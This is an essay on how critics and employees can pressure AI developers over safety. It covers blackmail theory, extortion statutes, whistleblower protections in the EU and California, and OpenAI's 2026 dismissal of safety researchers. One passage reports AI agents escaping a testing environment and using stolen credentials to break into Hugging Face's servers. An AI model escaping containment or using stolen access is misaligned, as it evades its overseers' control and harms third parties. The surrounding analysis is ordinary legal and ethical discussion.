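According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), the economist Walter Block objects that third parties often have no legal or moral right to the information. A neighbour has no right to know about an executive's affair, so selling silence about it takes nothing from the neighbour. This is a good objection to Lindgren's theory as an account of all blackmail, but it is much weaker when the secret is that a product may injure people, because those people have an interest in finding out.

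In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a blackmailer's victim, unlike someone who buys an ordinary product, ends up no better off than if the seller had never existed. Nearly all critics would fail this test, since most companies would be happier if their critics had never existed. But Nozick added a second condition, illustrated by a neighbour who plans to put up an ugly building on his own land. Paying him to abandon it is a fair exchange if he really wants the building, but if he drew up the plan only to be paid for dropping it, the payment buys relief from a problem he invented. A critic can apply this by asking whether they would still publish if no deal with the developer were possible.

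Nozick thought an author who came across a damaging secret could charge the person concerned for leaving it out of a book, provided the price was no more than the royalties the author expected to lose. Awkwardly, the same reasoning would let an author who learned that an AI model was dangerous charge the developer for silence, up to the expected loss in royalties. Nozick's calculation leaves out the readers, and Lindgren's theory better explains why they would have a complaint. The economist Murray Rothbard, whom Nozick quotes in disagreement, would have made blackmail legal at any price.

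A rival explanation for the ban on blackmail concerns motive. In *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, Westen (2012) traces the ban in the most puzzling cases to an intuition that people are to blame if their purpose is to cause harm, even when they reasonably believe the harm is the lesser evil. Westen thinks lawmakers who rely on this intuition are misapplying a sound idea. Motive would also be a poor guide for judging criticism of AI companies. Many people who expose wrongdoing are angry and would enjoy seeing the company suffer, but their motives don't change whether a safety report is overdue.

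### Threats, offers and warnings

Nozick tried to define a threat in his essay "Coercion" (1969). According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, he defines it as a proposal to make the consequences of an action worse than they would normally be. An offer proposes to make them better. A warning also tells someone that an action will have bad consequences, but the speaker has not chosen those consequences to pressure that person. A reviewer who tells a developer that her review will appear on Monday and mention the missing safety report is giving a warning if she would have written the same review anyway.

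Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends largely on what counts as normal. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs a task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick accepted the second description because the slave would prefer that baseline. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that baselines based on what usually happens are unstable. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making a poorer offer.

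A watchdog's baseline is largely its own past practice. If it publicizes every missing safety report, it does a developer no special harm by publicizing one more. But a developer has good reason to call it a threat if the watchdog has never covered missing reports before and starts with that developer just after being refused a grant. A published policy therefore makes a deadline fairer as well as more believable.

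A threat is not always wrong. White describes the view that whether a threat is wrong often depends on whether the threatened act is wrong. A coach may threaten to make late players run laps, and a prosecutor may induce a guilty plea by threatening further charges that the evidence supports. Blackmail is the hard case for this view because blackmailers often threaten to do something they have a right to do.

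*Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) treats blackmail as coercive whenever the threat is contrived, roughly meaning that the person would carry out the act only to make the threat work. This is close to Nozick's example of the neighbour, and it raises a problem for critics who follow the bargaining theorists. A critic who would rather not publish, but makes a binding commitment to do so to win a concession, is making a contrived threat. Yet it would be strange to call that blackmail if the critic only wants a report that the company promised to the public. Whether the critic would publish anyway is good evidence of whether a letter is a warning or blackmail, but what the critic asks for and who would benefit also matter.

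### What the statutes require

Courts apply extortion laws to the exact words of a message and to what the sender knew and wanted, so a small difference in the facts can change the result. A critic whose letter combines a demand with a threat should show it to a lawyer before sending it.

Three offences in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* are relevant. Section 875(d) makes it a crime to send a message across state lines that threatens someone's reputation, or threatens to accuse them of a crime, with intent to extort money or another "thing of value" from a person or company. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 876(d) covers the same threats sent by post. Section 873 makes it a crime to demand or receive money or another valuable thing by threatening to report a violation of federal law, or in return for not reporting one. A critic could therefore break section 873 by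 accepting money not to report a violation, even if the company suggested the payment.

American courts do not treat every threat to a reputation as extortion. In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), a woman who said she was Bill Cosby's daughter had demanded $40 million and threatened to sell her story to a tabloid. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury that any such threat was extortion. It noted that a customer may threaten to complain to a consumer agency unless the manufacturer honours a warranty, and a club may threaten to post the names of members who owe dues. Both have a plausible right to the money, and carrying out the threat may get the debt paid. Someone who threatens to reveal an affair has no such right, loses all leverage by revealing it, and can demand more after being paid. The court later upheld the conviction, since no court would have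 awarded her anything like $40 million in child support. Under section 875(d), the truth of the damaging story is no defence.

Most critics of AI developers want a change of conduct rather than money. This matters a great deal under the Hobbs Act, another federal extortion law, which has a maximum sentence of 20 years. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of someone who had emailed a New York official and threatened to expose an alleged affair unless the official recommended an investment. The court held that extortion under the Act means obtaining property that can pass from one person to another. Forcing somebody to make a recommendation is coercion, which Congress had left out of the Act. A promise to test a model more carefully does not look like transferable property either. But a group that demands free computing time or paid access to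 a model is asking for something with a price, and the justices did not decide whether the same definition governs section 875(d).

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, extortion is obtaining property or "other consideration", meaning anything of value, through the wrongful use of force or fear, according to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 518*. Under Public.Law's *Penal Code section 519*, the fear may come from a threat to accuse someone of a crime or to expose a disgrace or secret. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 523*, someone who sends a threatening letter with intent to extort is punishable as if the letter had worked.

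English law matters to critics of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Under section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*, blackmail is an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gain or with intent to cause someone a loss. The gain or loss must be in money or other property, but the demand can be for anything. A critic who demands that a developer cancel a profitable product, intending it to lose the income, might meet the loss requirement without asking for money.

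The critic would then have to rely on the demand being warranted. It is warranted only if the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper means of reinforcing it. A campaigner may sincerely think a developer should delay a model and still know that threatening to expose an engineer's medical history is not a proper way to get the delay.

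### Four letters to a developer

The table compares four invented letters from an advocacy group.

| What the group writes | Is the criticism about the ask? | Who gains if the developer agrees? | Is silence for sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish your safety report by the 30th, or we will say that it is missing | Yes | People who rely on the report | No |
| Fund our group, or we publish | No | The group | Yes, for money |
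| Change this policy, or we reveal an executive's private life | No | Perhaps the public | Yes, for a policy |
| We publish on the 30th and will include your reply | There is no ask beyond a reply | Readers, and the developer if the draft has mistakes | No |

The demand for the safety report resembles the club's threat to post a list of unpaid dues. If the developer publishes the report, it is no longer missing, so the group has no damaging fact left to hide. If the developer refuses, the group's post may lead to the report's release by prompting other people to ask for it. The group gets no money or property. It should still avoid promising never to mention that the report was late, because it would then be trading its silence about a true and possibly useful fact.

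Asking a developer for funding in exchange for not criticizing it publicly is the clearest case of blackmail, even if the payment is called a research grant or a consulting contract. In 2019 the lawyer Michael Avenatti, who represented a basketball coach, told Nike that he would hold a press conference about corruption in youth basketball unless it paid the coach $1.5 million and hired Avenatti and another lawyer to investigate the company for $15 million to $25 million. Nike's lawyer asked whether it could avoid the press conference without hiring them, and Avenatti refused to answer. A jury convicted him of extortion, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2023 because even a valid claim by the coach would have given Avenatti no right to be hired. An AI safety group likewise has no right to a developer's money, even if it intends to spend it on preventing disasters.

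Researchers can run into the same problem with bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer for reports of flaws in their models. A researcher who has met the published conditions can reasonably tell a developer to pay the promised reward or face a public complaint about the unpaid debt. A researcher who demands $50,000 for not publishing a jailbreak has no claim to the money, even if the jailbreak is real and the price is modest.

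The threat to reveal an executive's private life is harder to classify legally, because the group wants a policy change rather than money. The facts resemble those in *Sekhar*, where the Supreme Court found coercion rather than extortion, but state law may be stricter. The threat is morally worse than the demand for the safety report, even if the policy change would save lives, because the affair has nothing to do with the policy and the executive's family would suffer for a decision they did not make. Levy (2007), in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*, bases the case against blackmail on emotional injury, and argues that disclosure stays legal only because society values free speech more. That reasoning fits the executive well but is less useful for threats to a company, which cannot suffer emotional injury. The answer would change if the secret concerned the executive's work.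 If she secretly owned shares in the firm that tests her company's models, the group could criticise the conflict of interest and ask the company to end it.

The letter about the 30th is a warning, provided the group means it. The developer cannot pay to stop the post, but it can correct errors, and it can change what the post reports by fixing the problem first. The group gives up some private leverage because it will publish something whatever the developer does. Whatever the letter says, if an executive calls to ask what it would take to stop the post and the group names a sum, the group is offering to sell its silence. The group should agree in advance to accept corrections, and perhaps a short delay while the company repairs a flaw, but no payment.

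### When the developer is happy to pay

Suppose a developer willingly pays a researcher to keep quiet about a dangerous model. Both are better off, and the researcher may have made no threat. Elhauge argues that even an uncontrived deal like this harms third parties. Users, who had no say in the deal, keep relying on the model without knowing about the risk. The harm is the same if the company proposes the deal, as OpenAI in effect did when it tied departing employees' equity to a promise never to criticise it.

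Paying for silence stops people who were about to speak, and it rewards others for finding dangers and hiding them. This objection applies even if the researcher had no general duty to publish. Many people who know of a problem say nothing without being paid, and in a single case, paid silence may be no more harmful than theirs.

The objection also applies to critics who never ask for money. A group that promises to keep quiet if a developer adopts a safety policy is trading silence too, though the public never authorized the trade. The public loses little if the new policy removes the danger, but if the developer needs six months to put it into effect, people will run the risk in the meantime without knowing it. Secrecy can still protect them when the danger is a jailbreak that attackers would learn from publication, but not when a model gives dangerous medical advice and users could avoid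 the harm by no longer asking it about their health. In that case, the group can offer to end its campaign and credit the company for the fix, but it should warn users immediately.

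## What critics risk at each step and what the law protects

OpenAI tied departing employees' equity to their silence, a kind of pressure that works only on insiders. An employee who sends her company an angry letter risks more than the friendly contact an outsider might lose, because the company controls her salary, shares and references. If she is in the United States on an H-1B work visa, losing her job also leaves her about 60 days to find another employer or leave the country.

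An outside group that tests models at a developer's invitation can lose that invitation, and an outside researcher who probes a model for flaws may lose their account. But outsiders can usually publish a damaging fact they find, whereas an employee has probably signed a contract that forbids it.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing non-public information, such as test results or the design of a model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based on public facts. A former employee who writes that a safety report is late, a fact anyone can check, would break a non-disparagement agreement but not a confidentiality agreement.

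Neither a confidentiality agreement nor a non-disparagement agreement normally stops an employee from writing to her manager or the board. Confidentiality becomes a problem when she approaches any third party, whether an investor, a safety researcher or a journalist. She may be able to announce that she has made a complaint if she gives no details, though the company may disagree about what counts as a detail. In a public post or an open letter she has to leave out her best evidence, so employees' public warnings often sound vaguer than their knowledge warrants. A non-disparagement agreement rules out all the public steps, however careful she is.

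American law limits both kinds of agreement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, does not let companies stop anyone from reporting possible violations to it. Federal trade-secrets law also protects a person who gives a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. So an employee can usually get legal advice before taking any other step.

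OpenAI's exit agreements, which the news site Vox revealed in May 2024, also forbade departing staff to disclose that they had promised not to criticise the company. Leaving a job usually makes criticism safer because the employer can no longer fire the critic, but at OpenAI that was when staff faced the largest penalty, the loss of their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They credit press coverage rather than the law with making OpenAI back down. The company released most former staff from the promise, but this did not settle everything the five senators asked about that summer. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) describes an SEC complaint in which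 OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegal.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Verge reported that six of them stayed anonymous and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google, endorsed it. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that the letter asked for protection for people who raise concerns, both inside companies and with the public. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for them because those laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

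They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
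4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go public directly. The letter doesn't specify how long an employee should wait before concluding that a process has failed, or who decides whether it is adequate. An employee and her employer will probably disagree on both points, and the employer can act on its view by firing her.

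Developers have adopted the less demanding principles. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. In the revision, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy and said it would not impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns. Neither company promised to tolerate employees publishing confidential information as a last resort. That is the hardest principle for a company to accept, since an employee could be wrong about the danger and still reveal secrets that are valuable to competitors.

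A written policy also doesn't establish why someone was fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

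### The European Union's rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets time limits for responding to reports. It protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, as long as they have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. The company has seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do. Whistleblowers can also go directly to a public authority, which has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

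The directive protects her if she goes public in any of these situations:

- She has reported to an authority, whether or not she tried the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could not be undone.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the company could destroy the evidence.

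Suppose an employee reports internally on 1 March. The company acknowledges the report on 8 March and has until 8 June to respond. If she then goes to an authority that takes a week to acknowledge her report, she may have to wait until 15 September, or 15 December if the authority uses all six months. If she had gone to the authority on 1 March, its deadline would have been 8 June or 8 September. That is still slow for AI, so the exception for imminent danger is very important. It resembles the Red Cross's exception for when private appeals are hopeless, but it depends on urgency.

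The retaliation exception lets an employee go straight to a newspaper only if she has grounds to think that reporting to an authority would itself put her at risk. Fear of a vindictive manager is not enough, because she may already bypass the manager and report to the authority.

Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that it had justified grounds other than the report. She does not have to prove that it meant to punish her. A rule like this would have helped the executive OpenAI fired in January, if her objections had counted as a report of a breach.

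Since 2 August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those companies, had already opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. An employee who thinks a training run is reckless but lawful still gets little help, a gap the Right to Warn signers complained about. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it does more for a developer's staff in Dublin or Paris than for those in San Francisco. Google DeepMind's employees in London rely on a separate British law.

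### California and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier model developers if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to discover a problem may not qualify. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

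The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. These recipients do not include journalists or outside safety groups.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. SB 53 doesn't specify when an employee should stop relying on the channel, but she can use the monthly updates to judge whether it is working. If two in a row describe no new work, she has a good reason to write to the Attorney General, although the law doesn't require her to wait that long.

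| Where the employee takes the concern | EU directive, for breaches of the AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal channel | Protected; response due three months after acknowledgement | Protected; monthly updates at large developers |
| Public authority | Protected, even without an internal report | Protected if it is the Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Outside safety group, in private | Generally not protected | Not protected |
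| Press or public | Protected on the conditions above | Not protected |

The biggest difference is in the last row. European law protects an employee who publishes after following the steps and receiving no adequate response, but SB 53 does not give a Californian who does the same that protection.

There is no federal equivalent. In May 2025 Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report AI security flaws and violations to the government or inside their company. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it.

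### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. At the start of October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes.

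OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but didn't say what they were (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

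The three gave different accounts of what the company had told them. Korbak said the head of safety told him orally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which Korbak described as his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department had not acted. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, so that people can still check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

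According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. It found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. Disappearing messages can hide a breach of policy, but many people who discuss security use them routinely. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

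Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the same sensitive information or exposing itself to a lawsuit. Or managers may have punished conduct they had tolerated a month earlier. Either way, the remaining staff have seen three colleagues lose their jobs but still don't know which contacts with outsiders are forbidden, so cautious employees will avoid contacts that the company would have allowed.

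There was a precedent in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). According to Aschenbrenner, the leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything he thought sensitive (relayed by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*). An employee and a company can evidently disagree about what is confidential, and the company's opinion decides whether the employee keeps the job.

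The law probably would not have protected the three researchers for talking to outside groups. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, made this point in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). California law covers reports to the government or within the company, and Bullock knew of no law covering disclosures to private safety organisations. He doubted that there should be one, but said this did not make the firings right and withheld judgment until more facts came out.

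Bullock's doubt is reasonable, since a private group has no power to order a fix, and anyone can found one and call it a safety organisation. But regulators may lack the expertise to assess a report about a model's reasoning, which is why the Right to Warn signers wanted an independent expert body among the permitted recipients. A law could name approved organisations and require them to keep secrets. Until one does, an employee who works with outside evaluators should get written confirmation of what she may tell them.

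### A letter to oversight bodies that became public

On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, on the grounds that these bodies oversee safety there. The letter refers to readers on "this email thread", and CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) that the researchers had sent it to OpenAI's leadership before sharing it publicly.

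By its addressees this is a formal letter, but by its audience it is a small open letter. The researchers took both steps with the same document, and the text gives no deadline between them. They asked OpenAI to:

- keep its public commitment to place outside safety auditors within the company, and not use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR;
- preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models, and not proceed with developments that reduce it further;
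- publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

They also asked for the letter to be shared widely inside OpenAI. They did not ask for their jobs back, which made it harder to dismiss the letter as a personal grievance, though they used about a page to defend their conduct.

It is easy to check whether several of these requests have been met. Anyone can see whether OpenAI has published rules for working with outside groups, and METR can say whether it still has access. Writing the rules would also be a small burden on the company compared with stopping work on models that are harder to monitor. A letter that asked only for the rules and set a deadline for the answer might have been harder to avoid.

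OpenAI replied the next day in a public statement on X, defending the dismissals and disputing the researchers' version of events. The published extracts of the statement do not address the recommendations. Forlini also mentions an internal memo. None of the three oversight bodies is known to have answered.

The publicity did bring in people with more power. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI could fire them for it. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. If OpenAI replied, its answer has not surfaced. Within days of the first news reports, before the researchers published anything, Casar had already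 promised to demand transparency, so the researchers' letter was not the only cause.

The lawmakers' letter, citing The New York Times, also says that two OpenAI employees took the first step of the ladder months before the Hugging Face breach, warning executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. By this account, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar about the breach. The account is third-hand, but if it is accurate, the employees raised a specific problem with people who could fix it, without result.

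### Leaving, or speaking without a name

Some employees skip the private steps. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

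Coxon's warning cost him his Anthropic shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at the company for four months and that his shares would have started to vest after six. He still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made his warning more believable because he no longer stood to gain from exaggerating how powerful the company's products were. It also left Anthropic with little to threaten him with.

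Coxon expected that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners, but he was not reporting misconduct, and he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. SB 53 would have had little bearing on a prediction like that. His argument was about the whole industry, and an ordinary private complaint would have been an odd way to make it because no manager could have granted what he wanted.

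The response from inside Anthropic was unusually sympathetic, and two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. A company can easily agree with a general warning, because the warning doesn't commit it to doing anything by a particular date.

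Other employees kept their jobs and talked to a reporter anonymously. In November, *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training of new models to stop. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

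OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and pointed out that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. The sources got an on-the-record answer from each company without giving their names, while many signed letters get no such answer.

Anonymity makes the testimony harder to weigh. Some of the sources worked outside the companies, and readers can't tell how many were current employees or how many had seen the models themselves. A company also can't negotiate with sources it can't identify, so anonymity works better for a warning than for a request. An anonymous leak may also endanger people who had nothing to do with it. Korbak and colleagues felt they had to deny in their letter that they had leaked a story about OpenAI's Astra model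 to The Information, a technology news site. They said the story had undermined their work.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's outside critics

A developer can't fire outside critics, but it can sue them or draw them into a lawsuit involving someone else. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused it of abandoning its original mission. OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it.

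Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* describes how someone delivered a subpoena for the Midas Project to Tyler Johnston's home. OpenAI wanted every document and text message the group had about OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company. Johnston said it also asked which former employees, congressional offices and potential investors the group had spoken to.

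OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the request. He wrote that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued and that this raised questions about transparency. OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding some of its critics. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, had never taken money from Musk or spoken with him, and would have said so if OpenAI had asked.

Another critic was Encode, a small policy group that had worked on SB 53. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Encode had publicly accused OpenAI of using intimidation. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, so OpenAI understandably wanted to know who was funding the group. The objection to the subpoenas is that they were too broad, because a company can find out whether Musk funds a group without a list of the congressional offices it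 has visited.

Johnston later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of press coverage of the subpoena. A group without insurance may not be able to afford a defense if a company sues, so the subpoena could discourage criticism even if OpenAI never intended that. Anyone who receives a subpoena can ask the court to narrow or cancel it, but that takes a lawyer and money.

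The demand for names matters most to employees, because a worker who confides in an outside group may appear in its messages, and a court could order the group to hand those messages over. Groups that talk to insiders should record as little identifying information as they need and decide before any dispute begins how long to keep it. Once a group expects a lawsuit, deleting relevant records can be illegal.

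### How expected retaliation changes the choice

The previous steps of the ladder rest on the assumption that a critic risks more by going public than by complaining privately. For an employee, whether that holds depends on how the company treats private complaints. Suppose she values a private complaint at 30 points, counting the chance that it works, a signed public post at 40, and losing her job at −40. At a tolerant company, the chance of dismissal is 5% for a private complaint and 60% for a post. Subtracting the expected loss leaves 28 points for the complaint and 16 for the post, so she stays private.

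Now suppose the company starts firing half the people who complain privately. The complaint is then worth only 10 to her, while the post is still worth 16. Going public now adds so little to her risk that she should skip the private step. An employee who cares half as much would do neither, because the complaint is worth −5 to her and the post −4. By punishing private complaints, the company has silenced its moderately worried staff and led the most worried to go public. The figures are invented, but the effect requires only that a company punish private complaints almost as harshly as public posts.

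A developer also cannot use the threat of dismissal against someone it has already dismissed. The three OpenAI researchers wrote their public letter only after they had lost their jobs, and Coxon posted after giving up his. Former employees may still hold equity that the company can make hard to sell, and they may need references, but they have much less to fear than their former colleagues. A developer that wants to keep criticism private therefore has a selfish reason to be lenient with people who raise concerns internally.

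A California employee covered by SB 53 should usually start with a lawyer and the internal channel, then go to the Attorney General if the updates show no progress. Reporting to the Attorney General is legally much safer for her than publishing a mildly critical blog post, even though it is more serious for the developer, so the usual order of steps is a poor guide to her risk. The law doesn't protect her if the company objects to a private conversation with a safety group, though that feels less drastic than either. An employee in the EU has the same choices and can also plan for eventual publication, provided she keeps dated copies of her reports and the replies, where the law allows it.

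An outsider can follow the usual steps from private concern to public criticism, since retaliation is less likely and usually less harmful. When the evidence is already public, an employee can leave the criticism to an outsider. For example, if a promised safety report is missing from the company's website, an outsider can notice and write about it without learning anything confidential, and the employee need not contact anyone.

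## What a coordinated letter adds to single voices

An employee who is afraid to criticise her company alone may be willing to join colleagues in doing so. A coordinated open letter, the last step on the ladder, has three effects that the same people would struggle to achieve with separate posts.

The signatures show how many people agree and who they are. A company can blame one complaint on a personal grudge, but that explanation sounds weak when a tenth of the staff have signed. The letter also makes this agreement common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. It also spreads the risk of retaliation, because a company that would fire one critic may not be able to spare fifty.

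A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, would each sign a complaint if the other did. A colleague tells each of them privately that the other is willing. Both now know that they agree, but Ana doesn't know whether Ben has heard about her, so she can't count on him to sign, and he can't count on her for the same reason. If the colleague tells them together, each knows that the other has heard. A published list of names does the same for people who will never meet, but an anonymous staff survey doesn't if only the executives see the results.

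### Ten people who won't go first

Suppose ten employees agree with a draft letter, but each will sign only if enough others do. Two need at least two other signers, two need three, one needs four, two need six, and the last three need seven, eight and nine. The number of signatures depends on how the organiser collects them.

| How the organiser collects names | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Posts the letter and waits for volunteers | 0 |
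| Publishes once the four boldest people agree, then lets others join | 5 |
| Asks everyone privately and publishes all the names at once | 10 |

If she posts the letter and waits, nobody signs, because even the boldest two want other signers. If she publishes it with the names of the four boldest, each has the three other signers they need. The person who needs four then joins, but the next two need six and see only five, so nobody else signs. If she privately asks each of the ten how many other signers they would need, she learns that all ten will sign a letter with ten names on it.

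She also has to keep the list secret until it is complete. Suppose the company hears about the letter and persuades one of the people who need three others to drop out. Nine remain, so the person who needs nine companions has only eight and withdraws. That leaves the person who needs eight with seven, and so on until nobody is left. Such a collapse is much less likely after publication, because anyone who withdraws has to do it in public.

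Fear of being fired could explain the numbers in the example. If a company will fire two signers at random, however many people sign, each signer's risk is 67% in a group of three, 20% in a group of ten and 0.2% in a group of a thousand. Real companies are unlikely to choose at random. The letter's drafter and best-known signers are obvious targets, so a large group protects a junior engineer better than it protects an organiser.

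### What investors achieve together

The best measurements of collective pressure on companies come from studies of shareholders. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) covers 31 joint projects run by Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network founded with United Nations support. The projects began between 2007 and 2015 and addressed subjects such as corruption, water and carbon emissions. Through them, 224 investment organisations pressed 960 listed companies in 63 countries. The efforts involved an average of 26 investors, lasted about two years on average and usually took place in private.

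PRI recorded outcomes for 1,077 of these efforts, and 52.7% succeeded. The same three researchers had earlier studied a single asset manager and found success rates of 45.2% when it worked with others and 2.8% when it worked alone. The manager may have sought partners for its more promising cases, so this gap probably exaggerates how much working with others helped.

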